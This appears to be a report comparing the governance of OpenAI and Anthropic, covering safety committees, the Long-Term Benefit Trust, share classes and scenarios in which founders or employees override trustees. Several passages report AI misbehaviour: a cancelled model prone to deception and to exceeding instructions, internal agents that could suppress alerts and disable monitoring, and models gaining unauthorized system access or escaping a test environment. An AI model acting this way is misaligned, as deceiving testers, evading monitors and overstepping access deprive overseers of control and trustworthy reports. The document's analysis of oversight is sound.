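OpenAI had planned to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October 2026. It was to appear in ChatGPT and in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and to do more complex work with less human help, according to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026). On September 28 the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had scrapped the release after researchers raised concerns. Saachi Jain, who leads OpenAI's safety systems, said the model had done poorly on alignment tests. It was more prone to deception than earlier models and more likely to exceed its instructions. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quoted the company as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

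This is the clearest public case of OpenAI giving up a planned product for safety reasons. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credited the company for the decision but called it "seemingly unilateral" and argued that a private company should not be the one to make it. The known facts suggest that the ordinary procedure worked, with researchers finding a problem and managers accepting it, so the committee would not have needed to halt anything.

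Managers might have been more careful because they knew the committee could overrule them. They also had other reasons to be careful, since California had opened an investigation of OpenAI that month and another incident like the one in July would have been very damaging. Christiano had joined the committee 19 days before the news came out, but neither he nor OpenAI is known to have connected the two events.

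The committee is not publicly known to have halted a release or changed the terms of one. Its influence could be much greater than the public record shows, because outsiders would not know if it had quietly persuaded Altman to drop GPT-6.1 Astra. Some secrecy is reasonable, since managers may speak more openly about a dangerous flaw in private. But OpenAI could publish how many launches the committee reviewed and how many it changed without revealing any flaw. Christiano wrote that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results", but outsiders cannot yet judge his committee that way.

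### California's allegations about oversight

California's November 2026 suit focuses more on how OpenAI supervised its models than on how the Foundation supervised OpenAI. It accuses the company of ignoring warning signs, supervising its experiments poorly and deceiving the public about safety. According to Xinhua, the complaint also alleges that OpenAI publicly disclosed only 27 of the more than 80 losses of control it admitted to the state. Attorney General Rob Bonta cited OpenAI's October report that agents it used internally could suppress alerts and disable monitoring, Boone reported. If agents could do that, the reports that reached managers and the committee may also have been incomplete.

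OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri responded that the suit seemed to single out the company for a problem every major AI developer had identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published since July and to its stronger safeguards. No court has ruled on the allegations.

The state wants a judge to order changes at OpenAI, make it give up any profits from the alleged violations, and impose penalties of up to $2,500 on each defendant for each violation. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by the Foundation and one by the business, the penalties would total only $400,000, though it could count violations in other ways that produce far larger sums. A court order on how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more, because it would cover the internal work where the July attack began and where the committee's authority is least clear.

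Xinhua's account of the complaint includes no specific allegation against the committee. But the Foundation is a defendant alongside the business it controls, so it has a reason to reveal as little as possible about what the committee knew. If the committee had heard about the 80 incidents, Bonta could ask why it let the testing continue. If it had not, its rights to information did not keep it informed when it most needed to be.

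## How Anthropic's trust chooses directors and what it has done

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects and can remove a majority of the company's directors, and those directors can hold back a model or dismiss the chief executive. The trust has no known power to halt a release itself, while OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee does. Whether the trust restrains Anthropic therefore depends mostly on whom it elects and on whether its trustees find out in time if those directors fail to stop something dangerous.

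### One share and a majority of the board

Anthropic's 2021 investment documents provided for a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" that was to elect its first director in 2023. The company had lawyers look for weaknesses in the plan, and in 2023 it created the trust instead. When it announced the trust, Anthropic explained that being a public benefit corporation would not by itself make directors accountable to anyone but stockholders. It called the trust "a different kind of stockholder", with votes but no financial stake in the profits.

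Anthropic's trust is a purpose trust under Delaware law, with the same purpose as the company. The trustees must use their powers to ensure that Anthropic responsibly balances stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by its conduct, and its stated public benefit, as the law requires of a public benefit corporation. This duty is weaker than the rule at OpenAI, whose directors must ignore shareholders' returns on safety questions. If Anthropic's trustees elected only directors who promised to ignore profit, stockholders could accuse the trustees of neglecting part of the trust's purpose.

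The trust's power comes from its Class T stock. Anthropic combined the trust's 1,000 Class T shares into one on September 17, 2026, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The share has no expiry date and no economic rights, so the trust does not gain financially when Anthropic's share price rises. The OpenAI Foundation, by contrast, owns 26 percent of the company it oversees.

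The trust gained its board seats in stages, as time passed or as Anthropic raised enough money. Under the original plan, it would elect one of five directors, then two, then a majority of three within four years at the latest. Anthropic chose this gradual approach because it wanted time to correct mistakes in the design and thought a young company works best with few people to consult. The board has since grown to seven seats, and the trust fills four of them.

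Besides the company, only large groups of stockholders who have held their shares for long enough are known to have the right to enforce the trust agreement. People who bought their first shares in November 2026 would have to wait before they could help enforce it. Morley and colleagues do not mention any public official with that right, whereas two attorneys general can go to court if the OpenAI Foundation neglects its mission.

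For three years outsiders could not read the agreement. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a LessWrong post from October 7, 2026, loops (2026) urged the company to publish it, arguing that the public has an interest in knowing who controls increasingly capable AI. Two weeks later, a Wall Street Journal report, published in German by Bilanz as *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), still described the trust as opaque and its rules as undisclosed.

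The agreement became public on October 26, when Anthropic filed it with the papers for its share sale. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) lists the trust and founder agreements as exhibits 99.1 and 99.2. Publication resolves much of the complaint about secrecy, but by then Anthropic had used the trust as evidence of its good intentions for three years.

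The charter that loops read also refers to a "Voting Agreement" to which the trust seems to be a party, and loops thought it might oblige the trust to choose directors in certain ways. Rijo's list of the exhibits includes a stockholders' agreement and an investors' rights agreement, but nothing by that name. A private company's voting agreement usually ends when the company goes public, so this one may no longer matter, though it could have influenced the trust's choices before then.

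### What the trustees can do between elections

The Class T share entitles the trust to advance notice of certain actions that could significantly change the company. According to loops, these include transferring a majority of the shares and transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else.

The notice about models is useful against a power grab, because a chief executive who wanted to hand Anthropic's strongest model to an outside ally would have to warn the trustees. It would not help if the chief executive used the model inside the company. It also gives the trustees no veto. To stop the transfer, they would have to persuade the directors they elected or replace them before it went through.

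The Wall Street Journal's report in Bilanz describes the trust as able to block important decisions. That is probably true indirectly, because the directors it chooses can outvote the others when all seven seats are full. The trust can also refuse to let Anthropic turn the trust's special share into an ordinary one, though large enough groups of stockholders have other ways around it.

Trustees advise the board and the company's leaders on critical decisions, especially about the risks of AI and its effects on society. They can ask Anthropic for information and resources, though the company can refuse if the expense would be clearly unreasonable and far greater than the benefit to the trust. The right to resources could be valuable because part-time trustees who doubted a safety test would need someone to repeat it.

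Anthropic's prospectus explicitly rules out any trustee authority over daily management or strategy, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). In 2023 Anthropic had similarly described the trust as staying out of ordinary commercial decisions and concentrating on extreme events. The trust could, for example, make sure that managers had good reason to check future models for catastrophic risks instead of caring most about being first to market.

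Stokel-Walker could not find a clear statement in the prospectus of who has the final say on releasing a dangerous model, which is both an ordinary commercial decision and a potentially extreme one. Kevin Frazier, who directs a program on AI and law at the University of Texas, had not seen any explicit requirement that the board make such a decision.

The trust is much better suited to problems that develop over months, such as a chief executive who keeps misleading the board, than to urgent ones. If the trustees learned on a Monday that managers planned to release a model that Friday, and thought it unsafe, they could advise against the release, but managers could ignore the advice. The trustees could then ask the directors they had elected to call a meeting and vote to stop the release. If those directors refused, the trustees could remove them and elect others, who would have to learn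 enough about the model to overrule its makers. Four days would be very little time for all this, even with no legal delays.

### The trustees

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. Since then the trustees have elected their own successors, though they must seek and consider the views of the company's directors and chief executive. Morley and colleagues compare this to how hospital boards renew themselves. Trustees serve one-year terms so that they regularly reassess one another.

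When Anthropic announced one of the appointments, it explained that trustees hold no shares and receive none of the profits, and that it pays them only for their time and service. Nine people had served as trustees as of October 2026.

| Trustee | Background | Time on the trust |
|---|---|---|
| Neil Buddy Shah (chair) | Head of the Clinton Health Access Initiative; earlier a managing director of the charity evaluator GiveWell | 2023 to present |
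| Jason Matheny | Head of the research institute RAND | 2023 to December 2023 |
| Paul Christiano | AI alignment researcher, founder of the Alignment Research Center | 2023 to April 2024 |
| Kanika Bahl | Head of Evidence Action, a global health charity | 2023 to January 2026 |
| Zach Robinson | Head of Effective Ventures US, later of the Centre for Effective Altruism | 2023 to January 2026 |
| Richard Fontaine | Head of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank | June 2025 to present |
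| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | Former California Supreme Court justice | January to August 2026 |
| Ben Bernanke | Economist, former chair of the Federal Reserve | July 2026 to present |
| Christopher Stubbs | Harvard physicist who advises the US government on defense and technology | October 2026 to present |

Lichtenberg says Bernanke joined the trust in June, but *Anthropic adds ex-Fed chair Bernanke to its AI trust* (Stan, 2026) reported the announcement on July 9, and *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) also gives July. Bernanke may have agreed to join before the company announced it.

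The trust has not had its full five trustees since Matheny left. It had three for more than a year after Christiano's departure, and three again for most of the first ten months of 2026. Stubbs' arrival brought it to four. Trustees serve one-year terms, so when there are only three, two could probably decide not to keep the third. Frazier called the choice of trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals." He thought the founders' role in choosing the first trustees could help preserve Anthropic's mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence. Of the trustees the company chose, only Shah is left, but he has chaired the trust from the beginning.

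Cuéllar's departure raises a different doubt about independence. He joined the trust in January 2026 and left in August to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. There is no evidence that the prospect of a job affected anything he did as a trustee, and he had announced other plans when he joined. But a ban on owning shares does little to keep trustees independent if they can expect senior jobs at the company afterward. A rule against working for Anthropic for some years after leaving the trust would make trustees less tempted to please the company, but it would also put off some good candidates.

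### The directors the trust has elected

In May 2024, a year behind the 2021 plan, the trust elected its first director, Jay Kreps, who ran the data company Confluent. A year later it elected Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, who became the lead independent director. Chris Liddell, an official in the first Trump White House, joined in February 2026. Anthropic did not say in its announcement who had chosen Liddell, but loops concluded by elimination that it must have been the trust.

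The trust appointed its fourth director, Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, on April 14, 2026. Anthropic announced that his appointment gave directors chosen by the trust a majority on the board. This was about a year before the company's deadline. The trust had only three members at the time, so three people had decided who would hold the majority at a company that investors valued at $965 billion the following month.

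The majority lasted less than six weeks. Kreps stepped down on May 22, and loops presumes the reason was a conflict of interest. His seat was still empty on October 7. That left three directors chosen by the trust (Hastings, Liddell and Narasimhan) and three others: Dario Amodei, the chief executive; his sister Daniela Amodei, the president; and Yasmin Razavi, whom investors had elected. Under the charter in force before the share sale, the chief executive could break a tie as long as he was a director and had no conflict of interest in the vote.

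If the three directors elected by the trust had wanted to delay a model that summer and the other three had not, Dario Amodei could have cast the deciding vote. He could not have used the tie-break in a vote on his own dismissal, but that vote would still have failed with only three of six directors in favor. That same summer, on July 30, Anthropic (2026) reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems.

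The trustees could have restored the majority at any time by electing a fourth director. A good candidate can take months to find, and no dispute between the two groups of directors is publicly known. Still, the trust's formal majority has little value while one of its seats is empty, and the trustees apparently did not treat filling it as urgent.

The board's safety and risk committee consisted of Narasimhan and Liddell in October 2026, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a reprint of a Reuters report. The trust chose both, and neither works for Anthropic. Narasimhan has overseen the development and approval of more than 35 medicines, so he knows an industry where promising products have to wait for evidence that they are safe. But neither director is an AI researcher, so both have to rely on Anthropic's staff or outside experts to interpret the company's tests. If the committee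 could halt a release on its own, Stokel-Walker would presumably have found a clearer answer in the prospectus.

Because the trust elects most of the company's directors, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempts it from some of its usual rules, including the one that requires an independent nominating and governance committee. The trust was meant to make the board more independent, but Anthropic uses the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, a senior manager, on that committee. She also chairs the board, according to Anthropic's filing. The trust still decides who gets its own four seats.

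### Too weak, or the wrong people

*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an online critique written before most of these appointments, objected that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. Stockholders could apparently change or abolish the trust, on terms the company had not published. Anthropic had acknowledged that stockholders had this power when it announced the trust, arguing that nobody gets a new structure like this right on the first try, so a large enough majority of stockholders should be able to correct it. Morley and colleagues also call the trust a "modest experiment" and defend the override rule as protecting stockholders from the trustees.

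The reply explains why an override rule exists, but it does not show that the trust can win a serious dispute. Since then the trust has elected four directors and its agreement has become public, so the critique is partly out of date. The trust is not publicly known to have removed a director or opposed a decision by managers. That could mean Anthropic behaves well, the trustees settle disagreements in private, or they are too deferential. Outsiders cannot tell which, because the trust does not have to make any public filings about its work, as loops notes.

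When Bahl and Robinson left the trust in January 2026, both praised Anthropic's leaders, Bahl for how seriously they took safety and Robinson for how well their commitment had lasted as the company grew. Both had seen far more of the company than its critics had. But their comments appeared in Anthropic's own announcement, where criticism would have been surprising.

The most persuasive criticism today is that the trustees have too little expertise in AI safety. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body." The prospectus lists AI safety first among the fields in which trustees are supposed to be expert. Christiano, the only trustee to have made a career of alignment research, left in April 2024 and in 2026 joined the OpenAI committee that can halt releases. Anthropic's four current trustees come from global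 health, national security, economics and physics. Stubbs uses AI daily in his research and has written about whether AI-assisted results can be reproduced. That experience is useful, but it is not the same as knowing how a model might deceive its testers.

Anthropic sees this range as a strength, arguing that advanced AI will affect health, international security and society, not only technology and business. There is a good case for having generalists do the trust's main job, because judging board candidates takes experience of institutions and people more than knowledge of machine learning. Bernanke spent eight years running the Federal Reserve, which often had to make unpopular decisions, and he may be more willing than an AI researcher to confront a famous chief executive.

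The gap matters more when trustees advise on a specific risk or have to decide whether their directors are handling it badly. Neither the trustees nor the two members of the safety committee would easily notice that an important test was missing. Filling the empty fifth seat with an alignment researcher who has no ties to the company would largely fix this.

Some investors worry that the trust is too strong. Kahn reports that critics think the trust and the founders' special shares together leave public shareholders too little say over the company's direction. The trust could therefore face pressure from shareholders while safety advocates complain that it is too weak.

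### The end of the promise to pause

In February 2026 Anthropic gave up its unilateral commitments to stop training or delay releasing more capable models whenever its safety measures fell behind. These commitments were part of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, first published in September 2023. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, told Time magazine that it would not help anyone if Anthropic stopped training while its competitors went ahead.

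This was a good test for the trust. Anthropic dropped a burdensome promise because of competition, and the decision concerned long-run catastrophic risk, which the trust was created to consider. Under the policy's rules, changes needed the board's approval after it consulted the trust, so the trustees were entitled to give their opinion but not to vote.

The trustees were also in a weak position to insist. The trust had only three members, Shah, Fontaine and Cuéllar, and Cuéllar had joined the month before. Narasimhan had not yet joined the board, so directors elected by the trust held at most three of the six occupied seats. Even if the trustees had replaced all of them with opponents of the change, the new directors could not have outvoted the rest.

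The board presumably approved the new policy, because it took effect. The directors' individual votes and the trustees' advice do not appear to be public. The trustees may have objected unsuccessfully, or they may have agreed with Kaplan, which would be defensible because a pause by one company could give the lead to a less careful one.

Directors elected by the trust then held a majority from April 14 to May 22. They could have sought a new commitment in that time but are not known to have tried. Anthropic had not softened its position by October. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus to mean that Anthropic accepts having outside evaluators inside the company but thinks the whole industry must make any slowdown together.

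Dropping the promise made the overseers more important. Under the old policy, a failure to meet a written standard was supposed to lead to a pause, and the board could hold managers to it. Now someone has to judge in each case whether the danger justifies waiting, when a rival may be about to release a similar model. According to *The Filing*, from thesythesis.ai, Anthropic publishes reports on the risks of its models, and the trust can ask for an outside review of them. A critical review would give trustees without technical training a firm basis for acting, but they would still have to persuade or replace directors to change anything.

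On November 18, 2026, just before Anthropic's shares began trading, a statement organized by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, called the company "not a safe AI company". The organizers cited the commitments Anthropic had dropped in February. According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), the signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, and included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. The Center for AI Safety counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

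The statement also accuses Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The prospectus gives this charge some support. In Mowshowitz's reading, the company's core plan is to have AI improve AI, and it expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails.

Anthropic has long answered such accusations by arguing that useful safety research requires the most advanced models, and that only a commercially successful company can afford to build them and can push others to raise their standards. It has also sometimes made sacrifices for safety. Stan notes that it once withheld a model that had escaped its test environment.

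The argument for staying at the front may well be right, but it would justify almost any speed as long as a less careful competitor exists. Anthropic's managers are badly placed to judge when it stops being true, because they would then have to give up a lead they have worked for. The trustees have no such lead to lose, and they could ask candidates for the empty board seat under what conditions they would vote to stop.

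## How founders and employees can outvote or override Anthropic's trust

The trust has the right to elect most of Anthropic's directors, but the rules allow that right to be taken away. Until the company went public in November 2026, large stockholders were best placed to do this. The share sale gave the co-founders extra votes for the first time, as The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* had reported it would, and gave employees votes on a few questions. The trust kept four of the seven board seats, but Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as letting the co-founders and employees overrule the trust if they act together.

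### Five classes of shares

Anthropic now has five classes of common stock, and the public can buy only Class A. The table is based on the prospectus and Lichtenberg's account of it. "General votes" are those put to stockholders as a whole, including elections for the three board seats that the trust does not fill.

| Class | Holder | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, the co-founders and others | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of general votes in total | Full |
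| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires a vote | Same as Class A |
| F | The co-founders' company (one share) | 50.1% of general votes | None |
| T | The trust (one share) | Elects and removes a majority of the directors; no general vote | None |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on "certain limited matters" | None |

Selling more Class A shares does not reduce the co-founders' 50.1 percent. The prospectus warns Class A holders that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" that stockholders vote on.

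Anthropic's largest business partners have even less say. After the sale, Amazon owned 14.6 percent of the company and Google owned 13.4 percent, but neither has a general vote because both hold Class N shares (Zinner, 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*). Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and four other companies bought another $26 billion of these shares in a private sale alongside the public one. If a partner sells its shares to an unaffiliated buyer, they generally become voting Class A shares, but those votes are still part of the 49.9 percent.

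According to loops, investors also lost a board seat, which holders of voting preferred stock (the shares venture investors typically buy) had filled before the sale. The trust has four seats, and the co-founders' majority now decides the other three.

The trust's majority on Anthropic's seven-seat board may be vulnerable. Zinner notes that one of the trust's four seats needs an additional approval, so the trust can fill only three by itself. If the co-founders controlled that approval, they could reject every candidate and keep the trust's directors from ever having a majority.

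### The co-founders' share

The Class F share belongs to a limited liability company with seven members: Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* (Dina, 2026) reports that Mann is not a member, though Anthropic still considers it fair to call him a co-founder.

No co-founder controls the share alone, because a majority of the members must agree on how to vote it. If they cannot agree, its votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. For example, if the members deadlock over a shareholder proposal that Class A holders support by 60 to 40, the share's 50.1 percent also splits 60 to 40, and the proposal passes. Seven members can deadlock on a yes-or-no question only if someone abstains or is absent. Deadlock becomes more likely once a member leaves,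 because six can split three to three.

The share lapses if fewer than three of the seven founders remain in the company for 90 days. With exactly three left, two of them would control it, so the Amodei siblings could probably decide most votes if both were still there.

Members also have to keep a minimum number of Anthropic shares, according to Business Standard's September report on the plan, *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026). The minimum is apparently very low, as Lichtenberg writes that co-founders could give away 98 percent of their shares and keep their voting power. Each owns about 240 million Class A shares, between 1 and 2 percent of the company. If three of them remained and each had given away 98 percent, they would together own less than 0.1 percent of Anthropic and still cast 50.1 percent of the general votes.

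### How the override rule changed

Under the override rule Anthropic disclosed in 2023, large enough majorities of stockholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent. Anthropic did not publish the required percentages, but said they would rise as the trust gained board seats, because by then the company would have more experience and the stakes would be higher.

For three years outsiders tried to work out the vote thresholds. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, an online post, quotes one possible answer, a clause in an earlier charter that sets two alternative thresholds. The first required the agreement of three groups: holders of a set portion of the founders' voting stock, holders of half the preferred stock from the company's first major funding round (Series A), and holders of 75 percent of the votes of the other voting preferred stock. The second required 85 percent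 of all general votes, whoever cast them. Neither threshold counted the trust's share or non-voting preferred stock.

The post expresses doubt that this was the override rule and suggests that Anthropic may have been describing terms in the trust agreement instead. That was probably right. The charter in force in October 2026, which loops reviewed, contained no way for other shareholders to override the trust. It allowed the Class T share to become an ordinary share only if the trust and large majorities of several other classes agreed. Any way to dismantle the trust without its consent therefore had to be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic filed later that month.

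The new votes would change the effect of an override rule even if its percentages stayed the same. Under the 85 percent figure, for example, any group with more than 15 percent of the general votes could have blocked an override before the sale. Now nobody can reach 50 percent without the co-founders, who need another 34.9 points, or about 70 percent of the Class A votes, to reach 85. Investors would find it much harder to abolish the trust, and the co-founders might find it easier.

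Mowshowitz reads the new rule as letting the co-founders and employees overrule the trust together, and he doesn't mention outside investors. Other sources describe the employees' role less precisely. Business Standard, citing The Information, described their special shares as tie-breakers on some corporate issues. Anthropic refers to "certain limited matters" on the front page of its prospectus, and Popular AI refers to "specified protections". The most natural reading of these descriptions together is that the co-founders can try to override the trust but need the employees to agree. The descriptions don't specify how large a majority of employees is needed, whether each employee has one vote, or whether an override means replacing the trustees, reducing their powers or ending the trust.

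It makes sense to take this power away from ordinary stockholders when a company goes public, because anybody with enough money can then buy votes. A fund that expected higher profits without the trust could buy shares, help abolish it and sell at a gain. As long as the Class F share exists, buying Class A shares would not help that fund abolish the trust unless most of the co-founders agreed.

### Investors demand a faster release

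Suppose Anthropic's board decides to hold back a finished model for six months, but every outside investor wants it released now. The investors nominate their own candidates for the three seats filled by general vote. If four of the seven co-founders voted together to keep the existing directors, the investors would lose by 49.9 percent to 50.1, even if no Class A holder voted for those directors.

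If the co-founders were deadlocked, the Class F share would follow the Class A vote, and the investors could win all three seats. Their directors would still be outvoted four to three, as long as the trust had filled its four seats and those directors agreed. A lawsuit over the delay would probably fail, since directors of a public benefit corporation are allowed to put safety ahead of profit.

The investors lose this vote, but Anthropic still owes about $70.7 billion between October 2026 and September 2027 under existing contracts. Zinner reports that its commitments total roughly $900 billion over a much longer period, nearly all of it for computing and infrastructure. The company expects to net about $117 billion from the share sale. It could therefore get through a six-month delay, but it could not put off new products for years without finding a great deal of money elsewhere.

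Some of Anthropic's shareholders are also its suppliers, with contracts that determine when it can draw on their financing and what happens if it does not pay rent. Zinner cautions that having these rights is not evidence that any supplier has used them to pressure the company.

The co-founders also have money at stake. At the offer price of $83, each one's 240 million shares were worth about $20 billion. All seven have pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity, which would leave each with about $4 billion. That weakens their financial incentive to rush, though they may still want as much money as possible to give away.

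If the co-founders sided with the investors, the trust's directors could outvote the other directors four to three and delay the model's release. The co-founders would then have to accept the delay or ask the employees to help them override the trust.

### The trust's directors want to dismiss the chief executive

The trust's four directors could dismiss Dario Amodei by four votes to three if they all agreed, but the motion would fail if one of their seats were empty.

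If the vote succeeded, he would lose his job but could still influence the company. Holders of general votes fill his board seat, so the trust cannot remove him from it. If he also stayed in the co-founders' company, he and three other members could still direct 50.1 percent of the general votes. Altman was in a much weaker position at OpenAI in 2023, when he lost both his job and his board seat and had to rely on pressure from staff and investors.

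The co-founders might also be able to prevent the dismissal if they saw it coming. Under Delaware law, stockholders can change a company's bylaws, and bylaws can require more than a simple majority of directors for particular decisions. Unless Anthropic's charter or the trust agreement rules this out, the co-founders could vote for a bylaw requiring five directors to agree before the company dismissed a chief executive. The trust's directors would certainly challenge such a bylaw in court, but it could delay them when they needed to act quickly.

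The trust's directors would therefore succeed in dismissing Amodei at first, if all their seats were filled and they acted without warning. Whether he stayed out would depend largely on the employees. If they accepted the dismissal, the co-founders could not override the trust and would have to work with a new chief executive. But if the employees wanted him back, they and the other co-founders could challenge the trust itself.

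### Co-founders and employees turn against the trust

The co-founders cannot remove the trust alone. Their 50.1 percent does not count in elections for the trust's seats. The board would first have to propose any change to the charter, and the trust's directors are a majority of the board when their seats are full. Employees cannot remove the trust alone either, because their shares carry votes only on limited matters.

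If Mowshowitz is right, Anthropic's co-founders and employees would prevail over the trustees if they voted together. This is the greatest difference from OpenAI, where employees had to threaten to quit to defeat the board. At Anthropic, employees who agreed with the co-founders could achieve the same result by voting, and the company could keep operating. That is less destructive, but it also makes opposing the trustees easier for employees, since they would not have to risk their jobs.

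Employees could vote either way. Many chose Anthropic because of its emphasis on safety, and some would know more about a dangerous model than any trustee. If the co-founders wanted to abolish the trust to release such a model, those employees might refuse to help. But employees also work for the executives the trust is supposed to restrain, and employees who hold ordinary shares gain when the price rises. Much would depend on whether the ballot was secret and whether people dismissed by management before the vote could still take part.

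Until an override took effect, the trustees' directors could still run the company, investigate the dispute and dismiss executives. The trustees' best defense would probably be to explain themselves to the employees quickly and in detail, which OpenAI's directors never did in 2023. Explaining themselves would be harder if the evidence was confidential or the trustees had seldom spoken to the staff before.

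### Co-founders and the trust agree on a risky course

If the co-founders and the trustees all believed that Anthropic had to release a dangerous model because a less careful rival was about to overtake it, the board would approve the release, since together they choose every director. Class A holders could not stop it with 49.9 percent of the general votes, and the known descriptions of the employees' shares do not suggest that employees could either.

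A shareholder with $2 million of stock could still sue over the directors' duty to balance competing interests, but would probably lose. Large, long-standing stockholders can also enforce the trust agreement. Eligibility depends on how much equity they own, so Amazon and Google might qualify even without votes. However, both profit when Anthropic sells more, and they would have to show that the trustees had broken the agreement, not just taken a risk.

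In this case the co-founders and the trust prevail, and only outsiders such as governments and customers, or employees who refuse to do the work, could make them reconsider. This is also the least far-fetched of the four cases, because in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause when its safety measures fell behind, and no trustee is known to have objected.

### Whether founder control protects the mission

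Anthropic argues in its prospectus that its co-founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", as Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* (2026) reports. The best argument for giving them extra votes is that a listed company would otherwise be easier to divert from its mission. Dario Amodei owned only about 2 percent of Anthropic in August, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power For Founders Ahead of IPO* (2026). Without the extra votes, outside shareholders could have replaced the co-founders in the three seats that the trust does not control once the shares started trading. If the trust then left one of its own seats empty, the new directors could have blocked the trust's majority.

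The two special shares also protect the company from a takeover better than either would alone. Under Delaware law, a merger generally needs approval from both the board and the holders of a majority of the votes. The trust's directors can reject a merger on the board and the co-founders can reject it as stockholders, so a buyer who wanted to close the safety team would have to win over both groups.

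Critics of founder control usually argue, as Bebchuk and Kastiel did about Musk, that other stockholders cannot replace leaders who turn out badly. Anthropic's low minimum shareholding makes this problem worse over time. As the co-founders give away their shares, they have less reason to rush for profit, but they also lose less money if they damage the company.

Their votes also weaken the trust as a check on the co-founders. Before the sale, investors could have been a counterweight to the co-founders in a dispute over the trust. Now the people who can apparently overrule the trustees are the executives they may need to restrain and the people who work for those executives. This gives the trustees a reason to avoid serious disputes. The co-founders will also usually learn about a new trustee in advance, because the trustees must notify the board's nominating and governance committee, on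 which Daniela Amodei sits.

Requiring the employees' agreement at least stops the seven co-founders from abolishing the trust by themselves. Also requiring, for example, a majority of the Class A votes not held by the co-founders would make it harder for insiders to override the trust, without letting investors abolish it alone.

According to Fortune (2026), the scholars Fried and Reiter considered Anthropic's structure better than OpenAI's, mainly because a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could override the trust by ending it. They wrote before the share sale. If the co-founders and employees now control the override, investors have lost much of the protection that distinguished the two companies. Fried also worried about what a share sale would do to OpenAI. He told Fortune he would not be surprised if the company asked the attorneys general to change their 2025 agreement because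 its structure made a good valuation difficult.

Investors disagree about founder control. Many large institutions have opposed unequal voting rights for years, Lichtenberg writes, yet 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares. Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, found that among technology companies that have gone public since 1980, those with more than one class beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. This does not show that founder control caused the higher returns, because founders of the most promising companies may have been able to demand better terms. Returns also don't measure safety, since an unsafe product can harm people who never owned the stock.

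Analysts at PitchBook (2026) gave Anthropic's governance a score of 8.0 before the filing, but thought the details could lower it to 5.5 or raise it only to 8.5. They did not yet know whether the Amodeis would have founder control or whether the trust would keep its status. Axios suggested in June that some investors might pay less for the stock because of the company's public benefit duties. Anthropic still raised about $81 billion from the public before the underwriters bought extra shares, and the stock closed at $88.91 on November 20, above the offer price. Buyers may have approved of the structure, or they may have tolerated it to get a share of Anthropic's growth.

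### After most of the founders have left

When the Class F share lapses, Class A holders will have all the general votes and can choose the three directors the trust does not choose. The board will then divide into three groups of similar size, each serving a three-year term, according to KSL. With seven seats, two or three would come up for election each year. Major American companies have mostly moved away from staggered terms this century, electing every director annually so that shareholders can respond faster to poor decisions.

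Staggered terms slow down a hostile buyer. If the three seats elected by Class A shareholders were in different groups, a buyer with most of those shares could win only one a year, and would still face four directors chosen by the trust after winning all three. Staggered terms would matter much more if the trust had also lost its power to choose directors. They would then normally make the buyer wait for a second annual election to get a majority, instead of winning the whole board in one.

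Staggered terms could also make it harder for the trust to replace directors, because stockholders normally need a good reason to remove directors with such terms. According to the prospectus, the trust can generally remove the directors it elects. If staggering the terms ended that power, the trustees might have to wait up to three years to replace a director who had stopped listening to them.

Anthropic has also planned for the Class T share to disappear or pass to someone who does not share its mission, saying it wants to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". Directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions, KSL reports, but those would be a weak substitute for the trust.

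Mowshowitz expects the trust, if it survives, to run Anthropic once enough co-founders have left. It would choose most of the board, and no other stockholder would have a guaranteed majority of the general votes. An override that depended on the co-founders might then be unusable, or the trust agreement might pass the power to someone else. Trustees elect their own successors, so by then most of Anthropic's directors could be chosen by people whom neither its founders nor its investors had picked.

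## How similar arrangements have fared at other companies

Companies controlled by people whom no investor chose are rare in the United States but common in Denmark, where companies owned by foundations employ about 5 percent of the workforce. The best known are the brewer Carlsberg and the drug company Novo Nordisk. Foundation-owned companies generally do well, but their foundations seldom have to choose between a mission and profit. Overseers elsewhere who faced that choice have a worse record.

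### Denmark's foundation-owned companies

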